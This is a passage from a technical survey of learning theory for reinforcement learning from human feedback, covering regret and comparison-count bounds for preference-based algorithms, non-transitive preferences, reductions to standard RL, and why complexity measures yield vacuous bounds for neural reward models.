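Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of d_P√K + d_T√K for this case, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of √H in the transition term. They suspect that a more careful proof would remove this factor.

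Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability is a logistic function of a linear score, so it is not itself linear. The eluder dimension then grows to about r²d, where r = κ/4 is the ratio of the steepest to the flattest slope of the preference curve. The preference term becomes κd√K, the same form as the bound for LPbRL with known transitions. The two bounds are in different units, however, because LPbRL's regret is lost reward.

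For tabular transitions, the general theorem gives a weaker bound than the direct analysis of LPbRL. These transitions fit the linear form with one feature for each combination of state, action and next state, so d_P = S²A. Ignoring powers of H and d, constants and logarithms, the transition term has a factor of S²A in the general theorem and S√A in the direct analysis. With S = 100 and A = 4, these factors are 40,000 and 200.

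Recent work has reduced the dependence on κ. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that for logistic models the standard eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the range of the scores, so a different measure is needed. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, define one that accounts for the changing slope of the preference curve. The leading term of their bound still grows as √T, but κ multiplies only a lower-order term. The result covers one-step problems without prompts, and the lower-order term depends on the problem.

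### Preferences that no reward can represent

Because PbOP doesn't assume a reward, it also covers circular preferences. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple model that allows them. Each response has a feature vector φ, and the first response beats the second with probability σ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂), where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. With two features and vectors of length 1, φ₁ᵀΘφ₂ can be the sine of the angle from φ₁ to φ₂. Three responses whose vectors point 120 degrees apart then form a circle in which each beats the next in 70% of comparisons. No reward function fits these preferences, because they are not transitive.

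The usual goal in such cases is again the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats. It is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the judge's preference decides who wins. It maximises the win probability against the strongest opponent. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists when policies can be random. Chen and colleagues' assumption that an unbeaten π* exists therefore excludes no cases, and the policy that PbOP looks for is the von Neumann winner. When a reward exists and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy.

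PbOP's regret is a weak measure for this goal. In the circle of three, the von Neumann winner plays each response a third of the time and wins exactly half its comparisons against every policy. A learner that always gives the same response therefore has zero regret, although another response beats it 70% of the time. PbOP would drop that policy once the data showed that another beats it, but the regret bound doesn't reflect this.

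Wang and colleagues use the duality gap instead. For a single policy, it is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against the policy, minus the lowest win rate the policy achieves. The gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the constant response and 0 for the von Neumann winner. If verdicts depend only on the final states of the two trajectories, the learner can reduce the gap by self-play, running two copies of an algorithm designed for rewards that change from episode to episode. The copy that wins the comparison gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If each copy has regret at most C√K, then 16C²/ε² rounds are enough to reach a gap of ε. The method runs efficiently for tabular problems.

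In the model of Lee and colleagues, the score is linear in the d² products of the two responses' features. Under this model, the bound for PbOP grows as κd²√K. Lee and colleagues study a version of the game that includes a penalty on the policy, and they bound a measure based on the best opponent by d²√(T/C_min), up to constants and logarithms. Here C_min measures how well the available responses cover the feature directions. Their learner relies on this coverage because it plays the equilibrium of its current estimate without an exploration bonus.

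### Posterior sampling with general classes

Wu and Sun avoid PbOP's search through pairs of policies with random draws, as in PR-LSVI, their algorithm for linear problems. Their algorithm for general classes, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), assumes a reward again, with a known link function. It starts from prior distributions over transition models and reward functions, and repeats three steps:

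1. It updates both distributions with the data so far, using Bayes' rule.
2. It draws one transition model and one reward function.
3. It computes and runs the best policy for this draw. As in PR-LSVI, it also runs the previous round's policy, and it asks for a comparison only if sampled reward functions disagree, on average, by more than ε about the difference in return.

Wu and Sun measure the complexity of the class of functions that map a pair of trajectories to their difference in return. They can't use the complexity of the reward class directly, because comparisons can't distinguish reward functions that differ by a constant. Two such functions differ on the return of every trajectory but agree on the difference in return between any two. *OPRIDE* (2026), on learning from preferences with an offline dataset, also assumes that the class of return differences has a finite eluder dimension.

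A reward class with a small eluder dimension may have a larger one once unknown constants are added to the rewards. Wang and colleagues consider the class that contains every reward function shifted by every constant within a range of H. If the original class has eluder dimension D, their bound for the shifted class is of order H·D^(3/2)/α. With H = 1, D = 100 and α = 0.1, the bound is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. For linear rewards, the dimension stays at about d.

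Wu and Sun also change how the eluder dimension measures agreement between two functions. The ℓ₁ eluder dimension sums their absolute differences on past inputs instead of taking the square root of the summed squares. Two functions that differ by 0.01 on each of 100 inputs are 0.1 apart under the standard definition and 1 apart under the ℓ₁ version. At scale 0.1, they therefore agree on those inputs only under the standard definition. Because fewer pairs of functions agree on past inputs under the ℓ₁ version, the ℓ₁ eluder dimension is never larger than the standard one.

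Bracketing numbers replace covering numbers. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function and contains every function that lies between them at all inputs. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets of a given width that together contain the whole class. Brackets suit maximum likelihood because the upper function bounds the likelihood of every function in the bracket. A function in a cover gives no such bound for the functions near it, since it may assign almost no probability to a verdict that occurred. For the linear class, the logarithm of the bracketing number is again about d.

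With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret of PbTS is of order

εT + H²·D_P·√(B_P·T) + κ·D_R·√(B_R·T),

ignoring constants and logarithms. D stands for ℓ₁ eluder dimensions, B for logarithms of bracketing numbers, and R for the class of reward differences. The guarantee is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over problems drawn from the prior. Regret can be higher on a problem that the prior makes unlikely.

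For linear rewards, the last term is κd^(3/2)√T, a factor of √d more than for LPbRL, because D_R is outside the square root, whereas PbOP's eluder dimension is inside it. The smaller ℓ₁ dimension therefore improves the rate only if it is below the square root of the standard eluder dimension.

The number of comparisons is at most of order κ²·B_R·D₂/ε², where D₂ is the standard eluder dimension of the reward differences. For linear rewards, this bound becomes κ²d²/ε². In the earlier example with d = 10, H = 5 and a threshold of 0.01, it is about 22 billion, compared with 3 trillion for PR-LSVI. Both figures omit constants and logarithms. The PR-LSVI bound holds for every problem, not only on average.

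A second bound on comparisons, κ·D_R·√(B_R·T)/ε, uses the ℓ₁ dimension but grows with the length of the run, T. Ignoring κ, B_R, constants and logarithms, for T = 1 million and ε = T^(−1/4) (about 0.03), it is smaller than the first bound only if the standard dimension is more than 32 times the ℓ₁ dimension. Wu and Sun leave open whether one bound can combine the smaller dimension with the better dependence on T.

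Planning for a single draw is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the difficult computation in PbTS is updating the distributions. Earlier work on posterior sampling approximates this update by training several models on resampled data (bootstrapping), but the theorem assumes exact updates.

### Several imperfect judges

All these guarantees assume that every label follows the same preference function. In practice, labels may come from several annotators, experts and reward models that disagree systematically. Shi, Liang and colleagues extend the general bounds to M such sources in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each episode, the learner compares its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, and all M sources label the pair. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge, but its absolute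 errors must sum to at most ω over K episodes.

Their algorithm fits a preference function to all the labels, but gives less weight to comparisons about which the plausible functions disagreed strongly at the time. A biased label can shift the estimate most on those comparisons. The regret, measured in win probability against the reference policy, is of order

√(D_T·L_T·K/M) + ω(D_T + D_P) + √(D_P·L_P·H·K),

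with the symbols as for PbOP. This leaves out constants, logarithms and a small error that arises because the algorithm stores only a sample of its data.

Pooling the labels and treating them as unbiased can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which this approach has regret of order ω√K. For K = 1 million, M = 25 and ω = 100, ignoring all other factors, the weighted method's regret from learning preferences is about 200 + 100 = 300, compared with 100,000 for pooling.

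Over a million episodes, ω = 100 allows an average error of only 0.0001 in each preference probability. A source that is off by 0.05 every time has ω = 50,000, and the bound then grows in proportion to K. No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose one action is better than another by ω/K in win probability, but every source prefers each action half the time. This stays within the allowed error, and the labels contain no information about which action is better, however many such sources are added, so the regret can reach order ω.

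When the sources are accurate and the transitions are known, the learner needs about D_T·L_T/(Mε²) episodes to reach an average shortfall of ε. Each episode uses M labels, so the total is about D_T·L_T/ε² labels for any M. If the learner also has to learn the transitions, the last term of the regret bound doesn't shrink as M grows, because all the sources label the same pair of trajectories. The algorithm needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and its guarantee fails if the true value is higher.

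## Converting comparisons into rewards for standard algorithms

Chen and colleagues, and Wu and Sun, designed their algorithms specifically for comparisons. Wang and colleagues instead show how to reuse the many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms that already have proven guarantees. They turn comparisons into numerical rewards and pass these to one of those algorithms, which runs unchanged. From this they argue that RLHF may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

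They reject two simpler conversions. In the first, the learner asks for a comparison every time the algorithm needs a reward, so the number of comparisons grows with the number of episodes, and training has to wait for a person at every iteration. In the second, the learner starts by learning the whole reward function, as InstructGPT's developers did. Without a good existing dataset, it would have to find informative trajectories by itself, which is at least as hard as the original problem.

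### A label for every trajectory

The Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R) sits between the algorithm and the judge. It assumes that the learner knows the link function and that the true reward belongs to a known class. P2R first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference. It also keeps a set of plausible reward functions, which at the start is the whole class. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R does the following:

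1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise it checks how far the plausible reward functions disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they differ by less than 2ε₀, it returns the value that any one of them gives, without asking the judge.
3. If they differ by more, the judge compares τ with τ₀ m times. P2R returns the reward difference that best matches the observed win rate.
4. It then discards every reward function whose total squared distance from the labels obtained in step 3 exceeds a fixed limit.

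Every reward label is too low by the unknown amount r(τ₀), but this shifts the value of all policies equally, so the best policy stays the same. Most standard algorithms need a reward after each action, so for them P2R compares single state–action pairs with a fixed reference pair. The shift is then the same at each of the H steps, which again leaves the best policy unchanged. If people can compare only whole trajectories, the algorithm must learn from one reward per episode. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* treats comparisons as a weaker form of such rewards.

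### How accurate the labels must be

The labels contain errors, so the algorithm has to tolerate them. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust with sample complexity C(ε, δ) if it finds an ε-optimal policy from C(ε, δ) samples with probability at least 1 − δ, even when every reward is off by up to g(ε).

Tabular algorithms meet this condition easily. If each step's reward is off by at most ε/(4H), each policy's value is off by at most ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best for the inaccurate rewards is therefore within ε of the best for the true ones, so it is enough to run the algorithm with target accuracy ε/2 instead of ε. This argument applies because P2R's first step keeps the labels fixed, so they form a single reward function.

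The main theorem sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, P2R and a g(ε)-robust algorithm find an ε-optimal policy using

C(ε, δ) samples and κ²d²/g(ε)² comparisons,

ignoring constants and logarithms in the second count. Here d is the eluder dimension, at scale ε₀, of the reward class with constant shifts added. The number of samples is the same as for numerical rewards.

The bound contains d² because at most d different trajectories reach step 3, and each needs about κ²d/ε₀² comparisons. A trajectory reaches step 3 only if functions that fit the earlier labels still disagree on it, which can happen at most d times, so training pauses for the judge at most d times. The squared errors of all d labels add up, so each label must be accurate to about ε₀/√d, or P2R might discard the true reward function.

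Wang and colleagues show that any algorithm can be made robust to reward errors of 1/C, where C is its sample complexity. The modified algorithm replaces each reward with a random reward of 2H or −2H whose average equals the original. A small error in the original reward then changes the probabilities of the two values too little to affect the algorithm much over C episodes. But with a tolerance of g = 1/C, the number of comparisons grows as C², or as 1/ε⁴ if C is of order 1/ε². The paper's statement that the number of comparisons does not grow with the algorithm's sample complexity therefore holds only for algorithms that tolerate larger errors.

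### The tabular bound in numbers

For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with UCBVI-BF, a standard optimistic algorithm. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and comparisons of single state–action pairs, it needs

H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Take S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the range of returns from 0 to 10. With the same omissions, the algorithm needs 400,000 episodes and 16 million times κ² comparisons.

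The value of κ depends on the range of reward differences over which one takes the smallest slope:

| Range of differences | κ | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | about 22,000 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| −1 to 1 | about 5 | 410 million |

Wang and colleagues assume a minimum slope over the range from −H to H, which suits whole trajectories. But rewards of single actions lie between 0 and 1, so their differences lie between −1 and 1. The proof also works with this smaller range, provided step 3 looks for labels only between −1 and 1. This reduces the bound by a factor of about 19 million.

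Even so, 410 million comparisons is about 100 times the number of actions the algorithm takes in 400,000 episodes. The problem has only 400 state–action pairs, so the judge would compare each one with the same reference about a million times.

Much of this comes from using a general method on a table. The entries of a table are unrelated, so a learner could estimate each pair's reward separately when the pair first appears, without a set of plausible functions. Estimating a reward to an accuracy of order ε/H takes about κ²H²/ε² comparisons. Here that is about 2,600 per pair, or about 1 million in total. These figures again omit constants and logarithms.

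Repeating a comparison 2,600 times also conflicts with the preference model's assumption that every verdict is an independent draw. Someone who has already compared two items is likely to give the same answer again, so the verdicts would have to come from many people who all share one reward function. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a judge who ranks K/2 copies of τ together with K/2 copies of τ₀ provides K/2 independent comparisons, which reduces the number of queries by a factor of order K. They suspect that this saving is an artefact of the model.

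### Value functions and GOLF

For larger problems, P2R needs an algorithm that works with general function classes. One option is to learn a Q-function, which gives the expected reward still to come if the learner takes a certain action and acts optimally afterwards. The optimal Q-function is consistent from one step to the next, since each value equals the immediate reward plus the expected best value at the next state. The Bellman residual of a candidate f measures how far it violates this condition:

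f_h(s, a) − r(s, a) − E[max f_{h+1}(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. If f gives an action the value 5, the action's reward is 1 and f expects 3 from the next state, the residual is 1.

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) applies the eluder dimension to these residuals, with distributions over state–action pairs in place of single inputs. A distribution is independent of earlier ones at scale α if some candidate's average residual on it is larger than α, while the squares of that candidate's average residuals on the earlier ones sum to at most α². The Bellman-eluder dimension d_BE is the length of the longest sequence, at any of the H steps, in which each distribution is independent of those before it, all at the same scale of at least α.

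The distributions may be either those that the candidates' own policies produce or single state–action pairs, whichever gives the smaller dimension. For linear functions of d features, d_BE is about d. Jin and colleagues also construct problems in which d_BE is at most 5 but the eluder dimension and the older Bellman rank can both be arbitrarily large.

The algorithm GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting) keeps every candidate Q-function whose squared error on the consistency condition is close to the smallest achievable. In each episode it picks the candidate with the highest value at the initial state and runs the policy that is best under that candidate. With high probability the optimal Q-function remains among the candidates kept, so the chosen candidate's value is at least as high as the true optimum. The policy's shortfall is then at most the sum of the candidate's average residuals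 over the H steps, and the Bellman-eluder dimension limits how often these can be large.

GOLF needs about H²·d_BE·ln|F|/ε² episodes when returns lie between 0 and 1, where |F| is the number of candidates. It assumes that the class contains the optimal Q-function and is complete. On the scale of Wang and colleagues, where returns go up to H, H² becomes H⁴. With P2R and comparisons of single state–action pairs, the counts are

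d_BE·H⁴·ln|F|/ε² episodes and κ²·d_BE·d²·H²/ε² comparisons,

again without constants and logarithms. The factor d_BE appears in the second count because GOLF tolerates label errors only up to about ε/(H√d_BE). If d_BE, d and ln|F| are all 10, H = 10, ε = 1 and κ is about 5, this gives 1 million episodes and 2.6 million comparisons, with the same omissions. In general, though, no efficient method exists for GOLF's search for the most optimistic candidate.

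### Comparisons inside the algorithm

P2R treats the algorithm as a black box, and this costs comparisons. Wang and colleagues show how large the cost is with optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), an algorithm that keeps all transition models and reward functions consistent with the data and runs the best policy for the most favourable combination. OMLE can learn from one reward per trajectory, so people can compare whole trajectories. Combined with P2R, it needs about κ²d³/ε² comparisons. Two factors of d come from the main theorem and the third from OMLE's robustness, since it tolerates label errors only up to about ε/√d. (The third factor is strictly the dimension of the reward class without shifts, which is never larger.)

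Their purpose-built version, P-OMLE, doesn't convert comparisons into labels. It compares each new trajectory with τ₀ once and keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the highest. This removes the repeated comparisons. In problems where OMLE can explore with a single policy per round, the number of episodes and the number of comparisons are both at most about

H²·d_P·ln|P|/ε² + κ²H²·d·ln|R|/ε²,

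without constants and logarithms. Here d_P measures the complexity of the transitions, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of candidate transition models and reward functions.

P-OMLE's second term is linear in d, where the P2R bound is cubic, but it gains the factors H² and ln|R|. For linear rewards ln|R| is about d, so the term becomes κ²H²d²/ε², which is smaller than P2R's κ²d³/ε² only if d exceeds H². For H = 10, it is twice the P2R bound when d = 50 and a tenth of it when d = 1,000. The first term adds to P-OMLE's total, because P-OMLE requests a comparison in every round, even when only the transitions are left to learn. The number of comparisons P2R requests depends only on the complexity of the reward.

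### Where comparisons are harder than rewards

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues for showing that preference-based reinforcement learning can be reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning "under suitable conditions". One condition is that the learner knows the link function. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require this because the learner sees the rewards and can average them.

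Wang and colleagues prove that RLHF can't do without this condition by an example with three final states. The first beats the second in 70% of comparisons, the second beats the third in 80%, and the first beats the third in 90.3%. One action leads to the second state for certain. The other is a gamble that leads to the first state with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39. Two link functions explain the win rates equally well:

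| Link function | First | Second | Third | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Straight line, less steep beyond 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 |

The certain action is better under the logistic function, and the gamble is better under the other function. (The published proof swaps the two probabilities, which makes the certain action better in both cases.) The loss from choosing wrongly is small here, but no number of comparisons would show which choice is wrong.

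The second condition is that the link function has no flat parts, and a judge who never errs violates it. Suppose this judge always prefers the first state to the second and the second to the third, and the gamble leads to the first or third with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these verdicts, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The gamble is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second.

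Both examples rely on random outcomes. If every action led to one known state, knowing the order of the states would be enough to choose the best action. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models, where the trade-off is between prompts. No algorithm that uses only data on which responses people prefer can always select the best model, because the data don't show whether a better answer to one prompt outweighs a worse answer to another.

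Comparing batches of trajectories avoids the problem with an unknown link function. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes only that the link function is smooth, symmetric and increasing. Its algorithm repeatedly makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, and the judge compares batches of trajectories from the old and new policies by average return. If the new policy wins most comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. In a large batch, the average return is close to the policy's value, so the majority verdict shows which policy is better whatever the exact link function.

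The guarantee is weaker than those above because the algorithm approaches only a stationary policy, one that no small change to the parameters would noticeably improve, and better policies may exist. Under the bound, bringing the gradient of the value below ε takes a number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε⁶ and a batch size that grows as 1/ε⁴. In tests on two simulated robots, Zhang and Ying nevertheless used single trajectories instead of batches, explaining that the environments were mostly deterministic. When they generated preferences with a linear link function instead of a logistic one, the average return on one robot fell from 1,734 to 1,346 for an algorithm that assumed the logistic function, but only from 1,589 to 1,542 for Sign-SZPO.

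### The cost of an unknown constant

Even with a known link function, comparisons don't determine the constant r(τ₀), so the main theorem of Wang and colleagues uses the reward class with constant shifts added. The shifts hardly matter for linear rewards, but for a general class with eluder dimension D, they raise the bound on the dimension to order H·D^(3/2)/ε₀. The proof divides the possible shifts into narrow intervals and treats all shifts in one interval as equal. With this bound, the number of comparisons in the main theorem grows as κ²H²D³/ε₀⁴, so halving ε₀ can require 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

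This is an upper bound, but a simple class shows that growth of order 1/ε₀ can occur. Suppose there are 99 trajectories and 99 candidate reward functions, with returns between 0 and 10. Function i gives every trajectory a return of 0.1 × i, except that trajectory i earns 0.1 more. A learner that observes exact returns can identify the function after a few trajectories from the general level of the returns, and the eluder dimension is at most 5. A learner that sees only comparisons can't observe this level, so it has to find the one trajectory that is slightly better than the others. With shifts added, the dimension is at least 98 at scales below 0.1. If the special trajectory were better by only 0.01, the same range could hold 999 such functions, and the dimension would be at least 998.

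The example also limits the claim that P2R needs no additional episodes. The algorithm receives shifted rewards, so its sample complexity C must hold for the shifted problem. An algorithm that relies on the level of the returns to identify the reward function may fail with P2R's labels. GOLF's function class must also contain the Q-functions of the shifted rewards.

### Thompson sampling without a reduction

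In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) use the Bellman-eluder dimension without converting comparisons into labels. Their algorithm resembles PbTS, Wu and Sun's posterior sampling method, but it draws a Q-function in each round and always asks for a comparison. To update its distribution over Q-functions, it checks how well the rewards implied by each Q-function predict the comparison results. Computing these rewards requires the transitions. The main analysis assumes the learner knows them, but Feng and Fu argue that estimating them would add only lower-order terms.

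With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total regret of both policies is of order

κH·√(d_BE·B·T),

where B is the logarithm of the bracketing number. This leaves out constants and logarithms. By the usual conversion, about κ²H²·d_BE·B/ε² comparisons are enough for an average shortfall of ε. For linear functions this grows as d², compared with d³ for P2R with GOLF.

However, these comparisons are between whole trajectories, so κ covers differences from −H to H. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the logistic function, but their assumption implies about 22,000 for H = 10. With this larger κ, ten features, H = 10 and ε = 1, their bound requires about 5 trillion comparisons, compared with 2.6 million single-action comparisons in the GOLF example. Both figures omit constants and logarithms.

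The guarantee is also of little use for classes that are not linear. The proof requires a larger class that contains every distribution the algorithm might hold after seeing the data. This larger class is still linear if the original class is linear, but for a finite class, T verdicts can produce up to 2^T different distributions, so B can grow in proportion to T. The regret bound then also grows in proportion to T and no longer shows that the learner improves.

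The unknown constant also causes a problem in the proof. The proof bounds the error of the Q-function at each step separately, but verdicts depend only on the difference between two returns. If the class contains two Q-functions whose rewards differ by a constant, each verdict has the same probability under both, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Their values still differ, so the proof's error bound fails for such a class. The regret need not increase, because both Q-functions lead to the same policy. Wu and Sun's analysis avoids the problem by measuring only differences in return.

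## Why complexity measures give little for neural networks

A general bound holds for any function class, including the neural networks that developers use as reward models, but the number of comparisons it gives depends on the values of its terms. In the one-step case, Chen and colleagues' bound for their algorithm PbOP is D·L/ε² comparisons, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where D is the eluder dimension of the class and L is the logarithm of its covering number. For neural networks, D can be exponentially large, and the usual estimate of L exceeds the number of comparisons in any existing preference dataset.

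### A single neuron

The most common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, takes a weighted sum of its d inputs and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, and Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU can grow exponentially with d.

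The construction of Li and colleagues uses functions of the form

f_u(x) = max(0, ⟨u, x⟩ − 0.9),

where u and x have length 1. The function equals 0.1 at x = u and 0 in every direction at least 26 degrees away from u, so it is a small spike around one direction. A circle has room for 13 directions that are all at least 26 degrees apart. In high dimensions there is room for vastly more, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

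Suppose an opponent shows the learner these directions one after another, and the reward is 0 each time. The spike functions for the remaining directions also predicted these zeros, so the learner can't rule out a spike at the next one. The sequence can continue until the directions run out. This is the earlier example of one good response among a million, except that a single neuron can now represent any of the candidate functions.

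For spikes of height ε, the number of directions is at least (1/(2ε))^(d/2). With ε = 0.1, this is 3,125 for d = 10 and about 9 × 10³⁴ for d = 100. For d = 4,096, the number of features in the earlier example of a frozen language model, it is about 10¹⁴³¹. A linear reward on the same 4,096 features has an eluder dimension of order 4,096, ignoring logarithms. Learning from comparisons has the same problem, because every spike function is 0 at the origin and the same sequence works when the learner compares each direction with the origin.

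The bound for logistic models in the previous sections depended on the ratio r between the steepest and the flattest slope. A ReLU is completely flat over part of its range, so r is infinite. A "leaky" ReLU has a small slope there instead, say 0.01, which gives r = 100 and a finite bound of order 10,000·d for a single neuron. But this doesn't help for larger networks, because two leaky neurons can reproduce an ordinary ReLU exactly:

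max(0, x) = (leaky(x) + 0.01·leaky(−x))/0.9999.

Most theorems use the eluder dimension only for upper bounds, so a large one doesn't by itself prove that a problem is hard. Spikes, however, are hard to learn. Dong and colleagues prove that when the reward is a single ReLU, every algorithm needs at least order 1/ε^(d−2) samples on some problem to get within ε of the best action. For d = 10, halving ε multiplies this number by 256. The result holds even if the learner sees exact numerical rewards. Such a learner could simulate any comparison by looking up two rewards, so learning from comparisons takes at least half as many samples.

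Some nonlinear classes do have a small eluder dimension. A parity function is the product of some subset of d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Li and colleagues show that the class of all parity functions has eluder dimension at most d, although any generalised linear model that represents them needs at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, or about 10¹⁵ when d = 100. The eluder dimension can therefore give useful bounds outside linear models, but not for a class that contains narrow spikes in every direction.

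### Billions of parameters, millions of comparisons

The second term, L, is easier to estimate. If a network has p parameters stored in 16 bits each, there are at most 2^(16p) different networks. The natural logarithm of this number is about 11p. The table gives the number of comparisons for ε = 0.1 under the optimistic assumption that D = 1, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

| Reward model | L | L/ε² |
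|---|---|---|
| 4,096 weights on frozen features | 45,000 | 4.5 million |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 670 billion |
| 8 billion parameters | 89 billion | 8.9 trillion |

The last two rows match the smallest and largest of the eight reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Their developers collected 40 million preference pairs, partly with automatic labelling, and used 26 million after curation. This is one of the largest preference datasets, but by this calculation it is about 26,000 times too small for the smallest model and 340,000 times too small for the largest. The reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on training reasoning models, used only 82,000 pairs.

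With the same omissions, 26 million comparisons would be enough for a network with about 23,000 parameters, and 82,000 comparisons would be enough for one with 74 parameters.

Counting distinct functions instead of parameter settings hardly changes L. Many settings are duplicates, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. But for a layer with 4,096 neurons and 4,096 inputs, removing these duplicates lowers the layer's share of L by only about 30,000, out of 186 million.

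The estimate is so high because L counts every network the parameters could describe, but training starts from a pretrained language model and reaches only a tiny fraction of these networks. A bound that accounted for this could be much smaller, and some of the error bounds computed from a trained model, discussed later, are attempts to account for it. The worst-case bounds for general classes don't, because they depend only on the class, not on how the learner searches it.

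### Assumptions that nobody can check

Even with enough data, the guarantee holds only if the true reward function belongs to the class (realizability). A larger network can approximate more functions, which makes this assumption more plausible but also increases D and L.

Accuracy on new comparisons doesn't show whether the assumption holds. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% of verdicts correctly. If the typical difference in reward is 0.85, the Bradley–Terry model implies that even the true reward function would predict only 70%, because verdicts are partly random. But the reward model could also be missing something that matters to the judges. Asking many people about the same pairs would help to distinguish these explanations for those pairs, but not for responses outside the dataset.

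For longer episodes, algorithms that learn a Q-function, such as GOLF, usually also require Bellman completeness, the condition that one step of backward planning from any function in the class gives another function in the class. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that these algorithms solve a series of regression problems in which each target depends on the previous solution. The class must therefore contain a good solution to every problem in the series, not only the final answer.

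The survey cites a 1996 proof that without completeness such an algorithm can diverge, even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. In a small example with no rewards, each of two states always leads to the second. The learner estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, so the correct weight is w = 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for both states is 0.99 × 2w. Only a weight of 0 gives both states the same value, so for any other w, least squares can only approximate the target, giving a new weight of about 1.19w. The weight grows by about 19% each round, so an initial weight of 1 reaches about 5,500 after 50 rounds.

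In supervised learning, a developer can try a larger model when one fits poorly, but enlarging a function class can break completeness. In the example, the class that contains only w = 0 is complete. Allowing other weights breaks completeness, and then adding all constant functions restores it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that rich function classes may therefore violate completeness severely. It also cites examples in which realizability and good data coverage hold for every policy, yet no polynomial number of samples is enough.

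Some methods weaken the completeness assumption. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) replaces it with a coefficient that measures how badly the class violates completeness and that can in principle be computed. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) corrects existing value estimates. Its bound doesn't need completeness when the corrections use full observed returns, but includes an error term for violations when they use the estimated value of the next state.

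Completeness holds automatically when H = 1, because there is no next state. Language models that produce a whole response as one action fall under this case, so only realizability is in doubt for them. For longer episodes, PbOP doesn't need completeness because it assumes that its class of transition models contains the true one.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

PbOP computes a bonus for each pair of trajectories, equal to the largest disagreement about that pair among all preference functions that fit the data. For linear functions, the width of an ellipsoid gives this value directly. For neural networks, the learner would have to train two networks that both fit all past comparisons but disagree as much as possible about that pair. A prompt with 100 candidate responses has 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs its own search.

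The search may also miss the largest disagreement, because gradient methods can stop at a poor solution. The computed bonus is then smaller than the true disagreement, which violates a condition of the proof, and the learner may discard the best policy. P2R, the reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning, has a similar problem. It skips a comparison when all plausible reward functions agree, but failing to find two networks that disagree doesn't prove that none exist.

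*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reading sample-complexity bounds as targets for what the data allow and judging the computation separately. For linear models, the regression subroutine is reliable and takes little computation. For neural networks, the usual substitute is stochastic gradient descent, which often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

Even a perfect search would not make PbOP usable at this scale. The algorithm keeps every function whose total squared distance from the best fit is at most β, which is about 8L. For the network with 8 billion parameters, the estimate above gives β ≈ 700 billion. Preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so each comparison adds at most 1 to the total. After 26 million comparisons, the total is at most 26 million, far below β, so the algorithm has not ruled out any network and the bonus is the same as before the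 first comparison. To rule any out, the learner needs either a much smaller valid bound on the covering number or more than 700 billion comparisons.

### Sufficient conditions and harder problems

The bounds behind these figures describe how many comparisons are enough in the worst case, which may be more than a particular problem needs. Human preferences may contain no isolated spikes, in which case a reward model could need far fewer comparisons than the lower bound of Dong and colleagues. To prove this, one would have to assume a property of the rewards that excludes spikes. Limiting the number of layers or parameters is not enough, since a single neuron can produce a spike.

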